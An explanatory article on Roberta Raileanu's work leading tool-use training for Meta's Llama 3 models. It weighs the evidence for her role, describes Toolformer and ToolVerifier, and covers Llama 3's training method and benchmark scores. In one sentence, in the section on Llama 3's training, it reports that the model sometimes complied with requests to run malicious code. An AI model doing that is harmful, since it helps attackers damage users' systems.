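# Roberta Raileanu's work on tool use and agents for Meta's Llama models

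## Tool use, Llama 3 and the record of Raileanu's role

Roberta Raileanu is a computer scientist who worked at Meta from October 2021 to May 2025. Raileanu has written that the job included starting and leading the team that taught Llama 3, Meta's 2024 family of language models, to use tools such as a search engine. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists Raileanu among the people who spent longest on the project, but does not state anyone's role. The evidence that Raileanu led the tool-use work is therefore Raileanu's own account and some circumstantial support.

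### Tool use and Llama 3

On its own, a language model can only produce text from patterns fixed during training. It cannot look anything up or run a program. Tool use is a model's ability to request that outside software run and to use the result in its answer. The software might be a search engine, a calculator or an interpreter that runs Python code. The programmer Simon Willison defines tool use in nearly the same way.

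In *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, a lecture from a course on training language models, Nathan Lambert illustrates tool use with the simple question "Who is the president today?" Meta's training data for Llama 3 ran only to the end of 2023, so without tools the model can at best name whoever held office then. If it has access to a search engine, the model first writes a tool call, a short piece of text that names the tool and its parameters, such as search("current president of the United States"). The program that hosts the model detects this text, runs the search and adds the results to the conversation, so the model never accesses the internet itself. The model then writes an ordinary sentence with the right name in it.

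Lambert pairs this with a request to move a folder of research papers and rename the papers by date. This request requires changing files on a computer, which a better memory would not help a model do. Tools can let a model both get information and take actions.

The hard part of tool use is deciding whether to call a tool, which one to call, and what parameters to give it. Lambert calls tool use "a trained skill", and Meta trained Llama 3 on a few specific tools. Zero-shot tool use, also called function calling, is harder because a developer describes a new tool in the prompt and the model has to call it correctly without having been trained on it.

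Llama 3 came in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Meta let anyone download the models under its own licence. Meta released the two smaller sizes in April 2024 and all three in July as Llama 3.1, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* calls "Llama 3" for short. Meta's overview of the releases marks none of the April models as able to use tools. Among the July models it marks only the "Instruct" versions, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions. Tool use therefore arrived in July 2024 through post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, and that was when the public first saw any work a tool-use team had done for Llama 3.

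### From reinforcement learning to Llama

Raileanu earned a first degree in astrophysics at Princeton and a doctorate in computer science at New York University in 2021, supervised by Rob Fergus. The doctoral research was on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. During the doctorate, Raileanu interned at Facebook AI Research, Microsoft Research and DeepMind. In October 2021 Raileanu joined Meta's fundamental research group, FAIR.

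The research interests listed in Raileanu's CVs changed over time. The February 2023 CV lists deep reinforcement learning, generalization and self-supervised learning, but not language models or tools (Raileanu, 2023). Yet the first two papers in its publication list are about tools. Toolformer presents a method by which a language model learns to call tools, and a survey by Mialon, Dessì and colleagues (2023), which Raileanu co-authored, covers language models that reason, use tools and act. By the last months at Meta, Raileanu was listing "Agents" and "Tool Use" as interests and giving the team as "GenAI, Llama Research Agents Team".

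Raileanu moved to Google DeepMind as a senior staff research scientist in May 2025 and became lead of its Open-Endedness team that October. The team works on systems that keep learning and discovering without a fixed end point.

### Who led the tool-use work

Meta's paper ends with lists of core contributors, who worked on Llama 3 for at least two thirds of the project's runtime, and contributors, who worked on it for at least one fifth. Raileanu is one of more than 200 core contributors. Both lists are alphabetical by first name, so the order does not indicate rank, and neither includes individual tasks.

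Raileanu's listing as a core contributor is good evidence that she spent most of the project working on Llama 3, because Meta itself published the list. It is no evidence that she worked on tool use, since a core contributor could just as well have cleaned data or worked on speech recognition.

Of the eight Toolformer authors whom Raileanu names on the homepage, only Raileanu and Thomas Scialom appear in either list. Jane Dwivedi-Yu is missing, although Meta AI's staff profile, *Jane Yu*, gives the tool use of language models as part of Dwivedi-Yu's research. Scialom had a much wider job on Llama 3. The project needed someone with experience of tool use, and Raileanu was one of the few people on it who had published on the subject, which makes the claim of leadership more plausible. This still falls well short of proof, since Grégoire Mialon, first author of the 2023 survey, was also a core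 contributor, and companies sometimes choose leaders who have never published on the subject.

Raileanu is the source for the role. In the CV of February 2026, Raileanu adds "Tool Use Lead" to the entry for the Llama 3 paper. The CV from Raileanu's final months at Meta, which has a Meta email address at the top, has the same words in the same place, so they were not added after Raileanu left. Colleagues who knew who had run the work could have read that CV at the time, and posting a false title publicly would have been risky. This is some evidence for the title, though perhaps not much, as people seldom check each other's CVs.

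The CVs are also inexact in places. Both of the later ones date two of Raileanu's interns to 2022: Dheeraj Mekala, who worked on generalization to new tools, and Carlos Gemmell, who worked on teaching models to use the database language SQL. However, neither name is in the list of mentees in the February 2023 CV. Nearly all the Meta internships in the later CVs are dated 2022, which suggests that the year was copied from one entry to the next. Errors in interns' dates are harmless and don't cast doubt on the title, but they make the CVs an unreliable basis for a timeline of the tool-use work.

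On the homepage, Raileanu writes of having "started and led the Tool Use team for Llama 3". The claim to have started the team does not appear in the CV. Raileanu adds that the work enabled Llama to use a search engine, a Python interpreter, text-to-image models and Wolfram Alpha (a service that answers mathematical and factual queries), and to generalize to new tools. Raileanu kept both sentences on the homepage almost unchanged after moving to DeepMind.

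Most of that list of tools has outside confirmation. Latent Space, a podcast and newsletter for AI engineers, summarized the training on the day of the July release and named Brave Search, Wolfram Alpha and a Python interpreter. It did not name text-to-image models, but they may still belong on the list, since Scialom says in the same episode's transcript that the model can use "a search and imagination", which is probably a garbled reference to generating images. The list describes what the models could do and doesn't show how the people who developed those abilities divided the work.

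The homepage also omits when the team started, who was on it, how large it was and whom Raileanu reported to. "Led" could mean anything from setting the research direction and writing much of the code to coordinating a handful of people who did both.

The only outside publication that repeats the claim is a 2026 profile, Air Street Press' *Roberta Raileanu of Google DeepMind at RAAIS*. It says Raileanu "started and led the Tool Use team for Llama 3", which is the homepage's exact wording. Air Street Press gives no source for the statement, quotes no colleague and adds no detail about the team. It published the profile to promote the Research and Applied AI Summit in London in June 2026, where Raileanu was a speaker, and Raileanu had already spoken at an Air Street meetup in November 2024. Hosts normally introduce speakers using the speakers' own biographies, and the matching wording suggests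 that Air Street Press did so here, so the profile should not count as independent confirmation.

### The products

Raileanu writes on the homepage that "our research on LLM Agents" enabled new products with hundreds of millions of users, and names Meta AI (the company's chat assistant), Data Analyst, AI Studio and the Ads Business Agent.

The sentence is carefully worded. It credits "our research", which is a group's work, and it refers to agents, models that pursue a task over many steps, which is a broader field than tool use. The word "enabled" is vague. It would be true if the products ran on a Llama model that could call tools, and also if Raileanu's team had worked with the product engineers for a year. The user figure is for the products as a whole, and many people ask chat assistants for things that need no tool.

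The Air Street Press profile lists the same four products in the same order, but with less caution. It calls them "the products that shipped from this work", meaning the tool-use team's work, whereas Raileanu had described research that helped make them possible.

Joe Spisak, a director of product management at Meta, independently linked Llama to the company's products in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Meta’s Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*, recorded two days after the July release. He said that the value for Meta lay in Meta AI and in the technology it would put into Instagram and WhatsApp. He also called zero-shot tool use "a game changer" for developers. His remarks don't establish whether any of the four products depended on the tool-use team in particular.

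### Talks, colleagues and Meta's own accounts

Outside groups were inviting Raileanu to speak on tool use before the Llama 3 work became public, but the talks reveal little about Raileanu's role in that work. In March 2023 Raileanu was scheduled to speak on "Augmenting LLMs with Tools" at the research group CarperAI, then at Microsoft Research and New York University. That was four months before Meta released Llama 2, so the talks almost certainly did not describe a role on Llama 3. An invitation to a workshop on language-model agents at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, fits the Llama 3 timeline better. It dates from May 2024, between the April release without tool use and the July release with it. Raileanu's CV gives the venue and month but no title.

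Scialom would be the obvious colleague to ask about Raileanu's role. Latent Space introduced Scialom as the person who had led post-training, the stage where tool use was added, for Llama 2 and then for Llama 3. One of the hosts mentioned Toolformer and asked whether Meta wanted outside developers to add tool calling themselves or meant the model to have it from the start. Scialom answered that it was there "from day one" and that Meta had also trained the model for zero-shot function calling. Scialom said "we" throughout this answer and credited no individual.

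Meta published an article on its careers site about people behind Llama 3.1, with surnames shortened to initials. It describes Melanie K. as leading the research team for Llama text post-training and Emily D. as tech lead for "post-training capabilities", which could well include tool use. It does not mention Raileanu or describe anyone as running the tool-use work.

People around Llama used the word "lead" freely. Latent Space describes Scialom as leading post-training, Meta describes Melanie K. as leading the text post-training team, and Sequoia Capital describes Spisak as leading "the team behind Llama". All three can be true in a project of several hundred people with leads for products, stages of training and single capabilities, and the title "Tool Use Lead" fits that arrangement. Raileanu most likely ran one part of post-training, under or alongside people with broader responsibility.

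None of these people contradicts Raileanu, and their silence is weak evidence against her claim. Meta's article features only six of the more than 200 core contributors. Scialom was answering a question about what the model could do, and Spisak was listing features to be excited about, so neither needed to name whoever had run the work.

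## Toolformer and ToolVerifier, 2023 to early 2024

Before Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, Raileanu had co-authored two research papers on training language models to use tools. Toolformer, from February 2023, lets a model learn a handful of tools without people writing thousands of examples. ToolVerifier, from February 2024, lets a model use tools that were missing from its training data. Meta later used a different method for Llama 3.

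Raileanu was sixth author of *Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023), a survey from the same month as Toolformer. The survey defines tools broadly, counting a robotic arm as well as a search engine because a model calls both in the same way.

### How Toolformer made its own training data

Earlier models had learned tool use from large numbers of human demonstrations or from prompts built for a single task. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) wanted to avoid both. They had GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, write tool calls into a large collection of ordinary web pages. GPT-J could call five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a translator into English, a Wikipedia search engine and a system that answers factual questions.

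The researchers gave GPT-J a prompt with a few handwritten examples of calls to one tool, followed by a passage from the web. In one example for the question-answering tool, the call QA("Where was Joe Biden born?") comes just before the word "Scranton". GPT-J then assigned each point in the web passage a probability that a call should start there. For most tools, the researchers kept up to five points where this probability was above 5% and sampled up to five calls at each. They then ran the calls and recorded the results.

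Many of these calls are useless, so the next step is a filter. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its loss is low when it gave a high probability to the tokens that really came next. Schick and colleagues kept a call only if its result made the following text easier to predict. For a call at position i in a passage x, they calculated the loss

L(z) = − Σ wₜ · log p(xᵢ₊ₜ | z, x₁ … xᵢ₊ₜ₋₁), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

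where p is GPT-J's probability for a token and z is whatever the researchers placed in front of the passage. The weights w fall from 1/3 for the first token after the call to 1/15 for the fifth and are zero from then on, so only five tokens count. They calculated this loss under different conditions:

L⁺ = L(the call with its result)

L⁻ = the smaller of L(nothing) and L(the call without its result)

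and kept the call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ.

The threshold τ was 1.0 for most tools and 0.5 for the calculator and the translator, which produced fewer usable calls. L⁻ includes the call without its result because a question can hint at what comes next, and the result has to help more than the question alone.

One web page contained the words "The Nile has an approximate length of 6,853 kilometers". Just before the number, GPT-J generated the call QA("What is the approximate length of the Nile?"), and the tool returned "6,853 km". The difference L⁻ − L⁺ was 2.08, so the call stayed in the text. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the result made the next few tokens about eight times as probable on average, while a threshold of 1.0 requires a factor of about 2.7.

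The filter also caught plain mistakes. In a passage about "85 patients (23%)", GPT-J divided 85 by 23 and got 3.70, which has nothing to do with the text, and the call scored −0.02. But the score measures how much a call helps predict the text, which is only a rough measure of usefulness. A calendar call before the words "Easter Egg Hunt" scored only 0.33, although the researchers judged it useful. A search prompted by the phrase "fast train to success" found a song from 1971 and still scored 0.92, just short of the threshold.

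Finally, the researchers put the remaining calls and their results into the original passages and fine-tuned GPT-J on up to 25,000 examples per tool. The fine-tuned model, Toolformer, can call a tool in the middle of a sentence.

### Toolformer against GPT-3

Schick and colleagues compared Toolformer with the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as Toolformer. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on some of their tests.

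| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls disabled | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing facts (T-REx) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Maths word problems (ASDiv) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Maths word problems (SVAMP) | 5.2 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| Questions about dates (Dateset) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| General questions (Natural Questions) | 12.8 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

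Toolformer clearly outperformed GPT-3 on facts, maths and dates, but GPT-3 had no tools. The maths result therefore mainly shows that a calculator helps more with arithmetic than another 168 billion parameters do. Much of Toolformer's advantage on facts also came from its question-answering tool, which is a language model with access to documents.

The researchers turned off Toolformer's question-answering tool for the question-answering tests because it had been trained on one of them, so Toolformer had to rely mostly on Wikipedia search. GPT-3 beat it on all three tests. Schick and colleagues attribute this to the simple search engine and to Toolformer's inability to rephrase a failed search. Even with its translator, Toolformer did not consistently beat plain GPT-J on questions in six languages.

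The researchers also wanted the model to decide for itself when to call a tool, but the evidence that it could do so is weaker than the main results suggest. In the tests, Toolformer started a call whenever the marker that opens a call was among its ten most likely next tokens. With this setting, it called a tool on 98.1% of the T-REx examples and on every example in WebQuestions, another question-answering test. With ordinary decoding, which always takes the most likely token, the figures were 40.3% and 8.5%, and the WebQuestions score fell from 26.3 to 19.3, hardly better than the 18.9 it got with no calls. With ordinary decoding, the model tended to call tools on the examples it would otherwise have done badly on, but it was much less selective with the setting that produced the higher scores.

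Schick and colleagues list several other limits. Toolformer cannot feed one tool's output into another, because they sampled every call in the training data independently. It cannot browse through search results. Small changes in wording can change whether it makes a call, and it does not account for how much computation a call takes. The method also needs a lot of text, since more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

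### What later work kept from Toolformer

*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) places Toolformer in the middle of the field's history, between prompting models to use tools and training them to do so with reinforcement learning. Later work has kept the general procedure of generating calls, running them and discarding the bad ones, but has mostly dropped Toolformer's filter, which kept calls that made the next five tokens easier to predict. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes how later datasets replaced annotated web text with invented tools and conversations, and how some keep only examples that pass checks on format, execution and meaning. Those checks are closer to what a developer cares about than Toolformer's filter was.

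Reinforcement learning goes further by having the model try out calls and learn from the results. *SING* (2026) contrasts this with Toolformer and similar methods, which train a model to imitate correct calls, and credits reinforcement learning with better decisions about when to call a tool and which one to use. But according to *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026), models that start with little knowledge of tools often fail to benefit from reinforcement learning, and good examples alone can give strong results.

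Schick and colleagues trained Toolformer on tool results along with the rest of the text, and they suspect this is why it got better at maths even with tool calls disabled. According to Lambert, developers now leave tool results out of the training loss so that a model does not learn to predict what an outside system will return.

Needless tool calls remain a problem. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that fine-tuning a small Qwen model on 6,000 examples of when to call a tool and when to answer directly raised its calls from 0.94 to almost 1.00 per task. A method using a probe, typically a small classifier that takes a model's internal state as input, cut calls by about 38% and lowered accuracy only from 89.2% to 88.5%. A model may therefore have the ability to judge when a tool is needed even when fine-tuning fails to bring it out.

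### ToolVerifier and the problem of new tools

Toolformer could use only the five tools it was trained on. To add another, the researchers would have had to write a new prompt, generate and filter new calls, and fine-tune the model again. In *TOOLVERIFIER*, Mekala, Weston and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to add tools without retraining.

Dheeraj Mekala did this work as one of the Meta interns whom Raileanu mentored, according to her CV, though the CV's list of publications omits ToolVerifier. Raileanu is fourth of the paper's seven authors. Jane Dwivedi-Yu, the second author of Toolformer, is last, a position that often goes to a senior researcher in machine learning. The CV's date of 2022 for the internship is doubtful. Mekala and colleagues invented their tools with Llama-65B because Llama 2 70B had not yet come out, so they probably did that part of the work in the first half of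 2023.

ToolVerifier splits a tool call into choosing the tool and filling in its parameters, and it checks the model's work at both stages. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to know where to buy an Audi Q7 within 10 miles. The available tools include CarLocator, which lists car dealers in a given price range, and CarFinder, which finds dealers for a given model and radius. The names are so similar that a model has to use the descriptions to choose between them.

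A fine-tuned Llama 2 70B first picks a tool from the whole list. The researchers then remove that tool and have the model pick again to get a second candidate. If the two candidates are CarLocator and CarFinder, the chat version of Llama 2 uses their descriptions to write a contrastive question about whether the user needs a dealer for a specific model and location or a list of dealers within a price range. The chat model answers the question from the user's request, which mentions a model and a distance but no price. The fine-tuned model then uses this answer to choose between the two tools, and should choose CarFinder.

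The second stage is similar, with Llama 2 and its chat version each proposing values for the parameters. CarFinder is an invented tool, but if it were real, one model might propose a radius of 10 miles while the other left it blank. The chat model would then get the user's request, a description of the parameter and a multiple-choice question about the two values. It can also answer "None" if the user did not mention the parameter.

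ToolVerifier chooses a tool from its name and description alone, but it needs three worked examples for that tool to fill in the parameters. Someone has to write those examples, so this is not quite zero-shot tool use.

Researchers at Meta were already having models question their own output. Mekala and colleagues cite Chain-of-Verification, a 2023 method that Raileanu also co-authored. Hu and colleagues explain that in this method, a model writes questions to check its own claims and then revises its answer. The method's first author, Shehzaad Dhuliawala, is another of the interns on Raileanu's list. ToolVerifier's new step was to ask how two options differ instead of checking a single claim.

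### The training data

Because the fine-tuned model only has to choose a tool, the tools in its training data don't have to work. Mekala and colleagues wrote eight by hand and used Llama-65B to expand the set to 60. They then used Llama 2 to generate similar tools for each, such as a bank-account tool that takes a person's name and one that takes an account number. After filtering these by hand, they had 173 tools.

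They then made 555 training examples, each with a request, a list of up to eight tools, the right choice and a note explaining the choice. To get the notes, they gave the chat model the right answer and asked it to explain why that answer was right. In 75 of the examples, the list contains only the correct tool and closely related tools.

The details of this tiny dataset mattered a lot. The researchers retrained the model on altered versions of it and measured tool selection on weather requests. Accuracy fell by 6 points without the 75 hard examples, by 5 when the correct tool always came first in the list, and by as much as 19 when they shortened the notes.

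### How much verification helped

The researchers tested ToolVerifier on 420 requests from a benchmark named ToolBench, covering weather, cat pictures and breeds, home search and travel booking. For each request, the model chose from all 17 of the benchmark's tools, none of which was in its training data. A call counted as a success if the tool returned exactly the same response as it did to the correct call. That can't literally be how they scored the 220 home and booking requests. The researchers had access to the real weather and cat services, but for home search and travel booking they say only that they "ensured correct syntax", following the benchmark's procedure.

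| Method | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, whole call in one step, one example per tool | 58.8 |
| Llama 2, two steps, one example per tool for selection | 67.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat, two steps, no examples for selection | 76.4 |
| ToolVerifier without verification | 81.4 |
| ToolVerifier, checking only the tool | 83.6 |
| ToolVerifier, checking only the parameters | 87.1 |
| ToolVerifier in full | 89.5 |

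The ToolVerifier paper reports an average improvement of 22% over "few-shot baselines". This is the difference in percentage points between ToolVerifier's 89.5% and the 67.6% of the two-step method with one example per tool. Llama 2 Chat did better with no examples for tool selection, and ToolVerifier's gain over that baseline is 13 points. The 22% figure is accurate as worded, but 13 points is a fairer measure of how much better ToolVerifier was than prompting an existing model.

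Fine-tuning accounts for 5 of those 13 points and verification for 8. Checking the parameters helped more than checking the choice of tool with a contrastive question. Part of the benefit may come from having a second model propose parameter values. When given the correct tool and tested only on the parameters, ToolVerifier reached 92.9%, behind GPT-4's 95.7%.

Mekala and colleagues also tested whether the contrastive question itself improved tool choice. On the 100 weather requests, ToolVerifier chose the right tool 91% of the time with the question. Accuracy was 70% when the chat model was simply told to pick between the two candidates, lower than the 82% achieved with no verification. The 21-point gap between the first two conditions probably overstates the value of the question, because the fine-tuned model made the final choice in the first and the chat model made it in the second.

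The remaining parameter errors were often failures of common sense. When a user gave only a maximum budget for a booking, the model sometimes entered that amount as the minimum price. This mistake caused 5 of the 19 booking errors, and the same confusion over floor area caused 4 of the 12 home search errors. ToolVerifier also handles only requests that need a single tool.

### Checking tool calls since ToolVerifier

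*GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025) also trained models on tools that are easy to confuse, but dropped ToolVerifier's question at run time. It generated weaker versions of existing tools and trained models to rank all the available tools before calling the best one. With this training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chose the right tool 90.2% of the time, compared with 75.9% for GPT-4o without it. Llama's accuracy was 83.7% without the ranking step. The advantage over simpler training shrank to about 3 percentage points when both the request and the tool were new, which is the case ToolVerifier was meant for. GenTool also handles only one tool at a time.

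Other researchers check a call against something outside the model. *ToolGate* (2026) describes a system that checks a tool's stated preconditions before a call and the result after it, and moves on to the next candidate if the result fails. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, used fixed rules to check shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) before running them, and caught 95.8% of the invalid ones while wrongly flagging 10% of the valid ones. Checks like these take little compute and don't depend on a model judging its own work. But they would not reliably catch ToolVerifier's booking error, because a minimum price equal to the user's maximum is a valid number.

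*TwinCheck* (Dai and Huang, 2026) came closer to ToolVerifier's approach by having a model compare a proposed call with one alternative. It does this only when the record of earlier calls gives a specific reason for suspicion, partly because earlier research had found that self-correction without new evidence can turn right answers into wrong ones. On 159 multi-turn tasks, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 45.3% to 58.5%. The gain came from the rules that detected when a vehicle command undid an earlier step, and deleting that command accounted for all 37 rescued tasks. The comparison contributed nothing, since the model accepted all 71 alternatives it saw in this test and a follow-up.

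ToolVerifier separates choosing a tool from filling in its parameters, a division now common in testing and training. *PluginEval* (2026) scores the two separately, so that a wrong tool doesn't also count as wrong parameters. *CAST* (2026) moves verification into the preparation of training data, where models label each action for invented information, broken rules and wrong tools.

Choosing among many tools remains difficult, and 17 tools is now a small number. Anthropic reports in its developer documentation, on the page *Tool search tool*, that its Claude models start to choose less accurately at 30 to 50 tools. It addresses this by having Claude search the catalogue and load only the three to five tools it needs. If Claude still picks the wrong tool, Anthropic advises developers in *Troubleshooting tool use* to describe when to use each tool as well as what it does, which in effect answers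 the contrastive question in advance.

*Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 survey of AI systems that do scientific research, found that most of these systems never check whether the tool they picked suits the task, although they can readily reject a call in the wrong format.

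## How Llama 3 was trained to use tools, and how it performed, 2024

The Llama 3 models Meta released in April 2024 were not trained to use tools. Meta trained the July models to do so with practice examples written by earlier versions of the model, then had human annotators compare and correct the model's messages one at a time. In Meta's own tests that month, the largest July model roughly matched or beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three of four function-calling benchmarks, but was clearly behind both on the fourth. It also sometimes complied with requests to run malicious code.

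### The core tools

Meta specifically trained Llama 3 to use three core tools. The model uses Brave Search for recent events and facts it has to look up. The Python interpreter lets it do complex calculations, read files users upload and draw charts. Wolfram Alpha helps it with maths and science questions. Llama 3.3, a later model, kept the same three tools, according to Meta's guide *Llama 3.3*.

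Raileanu's homepage lists text-to-image models, but the tool-use section of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't mention them. Meta's software for running Llama's built-in tools has a placeholder for an image generator, which developers have to supply. The homepage may therefore describe Llama as it ran inside Meta's products rather than the version Meta released.

Developers switch the tools on in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. Meta's *Llama 3.1*, another developer guide, gives the example of solving x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0. The model writes wolfram_alpha.call(query="solve x^3 - 4x^2 + 6x - 24 = 0") and stops. The developer's program runs the query and adds the result to the conversation, then the model gives the solutions, x = 4 and x = ±i√6.

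Tool use required a new message format, because the model may have to write several messages in one turn and send some of them to a tool instead of the user. Llama 3 uses one marker to end a message, after which it waits for a tool's output, and another to end its turn. Tool outputs have their own label to distinguish them from the user's messages.

### Synthetic examples, then human corrections

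The Llama team post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds. In each, they fine-tuned the model on examples of good answers, then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. The category "reasoning and tools" made up 21% of the fine-tuning examples and 6% of the preference comparisons.

The team began with tasks that need a single tool call. They gave Llama 3 a few examples and had it write requests that require a core tool, such as questions about events after its training data ended. For each request, Llama 3 wrote a call, the team ran it, and Llama 3 wrote an answer from the result. The team then removed about 30% of this data because the calls would not run or the formatting was wrong. A filter like this misses unhelpful calls, such as searches with badly chosen keywords, because they still run.

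The team next used requests that need at least two tool calls. Llama 3 wrote solutions to these that alternate between reasoning and tool calls, as in ReAct, a prompting method from 2022. The team also prepared tasks based on uploaded files of 12 types, including PDFs, spreadsheets and Python code. In these tasks, the model had to summarize a document, fix a bug or analyse data.

Fine-tuning on the synthetic examples gave the model basic skills, so the annotators had less to correct. The annotators then worked through conversations message by message. At each step, they chose the better of two possible messages from the model, or edited one if both had major problems. The conversation then continued from the chosen or edited message. Annotators could not rank or edit what a tool returned.

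Llama 3's annotators judged each message separately, which is useful because an answer that involves tools can go wrong in several places. If a model searched for the wrong thing but summarized the results well, a single rating for the whole answer would hide the bad search, while annotators judging each message could reject it.

The team made the annotators' tasks harder as the model improved, moving from single requests to longer conversations and then to multi-step tasks and data analysis. Some tasks took more than three steps, and in others a tool call did not give a satisfactory answer. Toolformer had not been able to recover from a failed search.

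Scialom, who led post-training, told Latent Space that Llama 3's post-training "doesn't have any human written answers there basically". This is only loosely true of tool use, because annotators could rewrite the model's messages.

The team dropped rejection sampling for tool use because it brought no gains on their tool benchmarks. In this step, which they used in most of Llama 3's post-training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, typically 10 to 30. A reward model trained on human preferences scores the answers, and the team fine-tunes on the best one. They do not explain why the step didn't help with tool use. Perhaps the reward model could not reliably tell a good tool call from a bad one that looked similar.

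The team also avoided the more complex reinforcement-learning algorithms. They tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Lambert, by contrast, treats training tool use at scale as a reinforcement-learning problem.

### Teaching the model when not to call a tool

If every training example needs a tool, a model can easily learn to call one every time. To prevent this, the team varied the system prompts in the synthetic data so that Llama 3 would use tools only when a developer had switched them on. They also added easy maths and general-knowledge questions that were answered directly, with tools switched on. Some of these questions came from WebQuestions, a dataset on which Toolformer had called a tool every time at its main setting.

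This was a sensible remedy, but the team gives no figure for how often Llama 3 still made needless calls.

### Zero-shot tool use from public code

For zero-shot tool use, each training example consists of one or more function definitions, a user's request and the correct call. A model trained on too few kinds of function may fail on new ones, so the examples have to be varied.

The Llama team took real functions and calls to them from the Stack, a large collection of public source code. They removed functions that would not run or had no description. Llama 3 then wrote a request to match each remaining call. The calls are therefore real code, but the requests may be more precise than what a user would type.

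Some examples contain nested calls, where one call supplies a parameter for another, or parallel calls, where the model makes several independent calls at once. For longer conversations, the team gave several copies of Llama 3 different prompts and had them invent the subject areas, tools, requests, calls and responses. They based this procedure on the one used for API-Bank, one of the benchmarks on which they later tested Llama 3.

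Meta gives a worked example of a zero-shot call in its Llama 3.1 guide. Reduced to its signature and description, the function is:

```
get_current_conditions(location, unit)
"Get the current weather conditions for a specific location"
```

The full definition adds that the location should be a city and state, and that the unit should be Celsius or Fahrenheit, depending on where the user is. The user asks what the weather is like in "San Fransisco", and the model writes:

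```
{"name": "get_current_conditions",
 "parameters": {"location": "San Francisco, CA", "unit": "Fahrenheit"}}
```

The user misspelled the city and didn't mention a state or unit. The model corrected the spelling and filled in the rest from the definition and its general knowledge.

In the same example, the tool returns a high of 76° and a low of 56°, but the final answer gives these as the temperatures in Menlo Park, a different city. This may well be an editing mistake, since another example in the guide asks about Menlo Park. Still, it shows that a correct call can be followed by a wrong answer, which is one reason to have annotators judge the two separately.

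In another of the guide's examples, a function that lists popular songs requires an integer, but the call supplies "5" in quotation marks, which makes it text. A program that strictly enforced the declared format would reject this call.

### How much came from Toolformer and ToolVerifier

The Llama team writes that its approach differs from Toolformer's because it relies on human annotations and preferences. That is true of the second step, but the first is quite similar to Toolformer's, since both teams had a model write tool calls, ran them and discarded some. Unlike Toolformer's filter, Llama 3's did not test whether a call's result was useful.

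Scialom, who also co-wrote Toolformer, told Latent Space that he moved on to Llama 2 and then Llama 3 because Toolformer's future was limited without a model that was good at following instructions. Unlike Toolformer, a chat assistant has to work out what a user wants and may need several tool calls to provide it.

The connection with ToolVerifier is looser. The Llama team cites the ToolVerifier paper (Mekala et al., 2024) when it writes that a varied set of functions, requests and correct calls is hard to generate. Mekala and colleagues had used invented tools, whereas the Llama team used public code.

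The Llama team cites ToolVerifier but does not describe using its contrastive questions, either in training or when the model runs, so the citation is evidence only that the team knew of the method.

### Benchmark results in July 2024

Meta tested zero-shot tool use on four public benchmarks. Nexus, API-Bank and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) cover a range of functions, while API-Bench tests calls that load machine-learning models from public libraries. The scores are percentages of correct calls, with 95% confidence intervals.

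| Model | Nexus | API-Bank | API-Bench | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.5 ± 4.1 | 82.6 ± 3.8 | 8.2 ± 1.3 | 76.1 ± 2.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.7 ± 4.2 | 90.0 ± 3.0 | 29.7 ± 2.1 | 84.8 ± 1.7 |
| Llama 3 405B | 58.7 ± 4.1 | 92.3 ± 2.6 | 35.3 ± 2.2 | 88.5 ± 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.1 ± 4.2 | 91.3 ± 2.8 | 41.4 ± 2.3 | 80.5 ± 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.7 ± 4.2 | 92.6 ± 2.6 | 60.0 ± 2.3 | 90.2 ± 1.4 |

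The team calculated the margins as 1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/N), where S is the score as a fraction and N is the number of questions. By this formula, Nexus had roughly 550 questions and API-Bank roughly 400. The margins account only for the limited number of questions, so the real uncertainty is larger.

On Nexus, the 405B model was well ahead of Claude, but its lead over GPT-4o was too small to mean much. API-Bank was effectively a three-way tie. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* puts Llama 0.6 points behind Claude in its text and 0.3 in its table, but the margins of error are too wide for either gap to matter. The similarity between API-Bank and some of Llama 3's training data is a bigger concern because it may have raised Llama's score. On BFCL, the 405B model beat GPT-4o by 8 points and was slightly behind Claude.

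Llama 3 was weakest on API-Bench, where the 405B model scored 35.3%, against 60.0% for Claude and 36.3% for even the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Llama team discusses the other three benchmarks in the text but not this one. Its overview of the main results includes only Nexus and BFCL, so the overview alone gives too favourable an impression of Llama 3's tool use.

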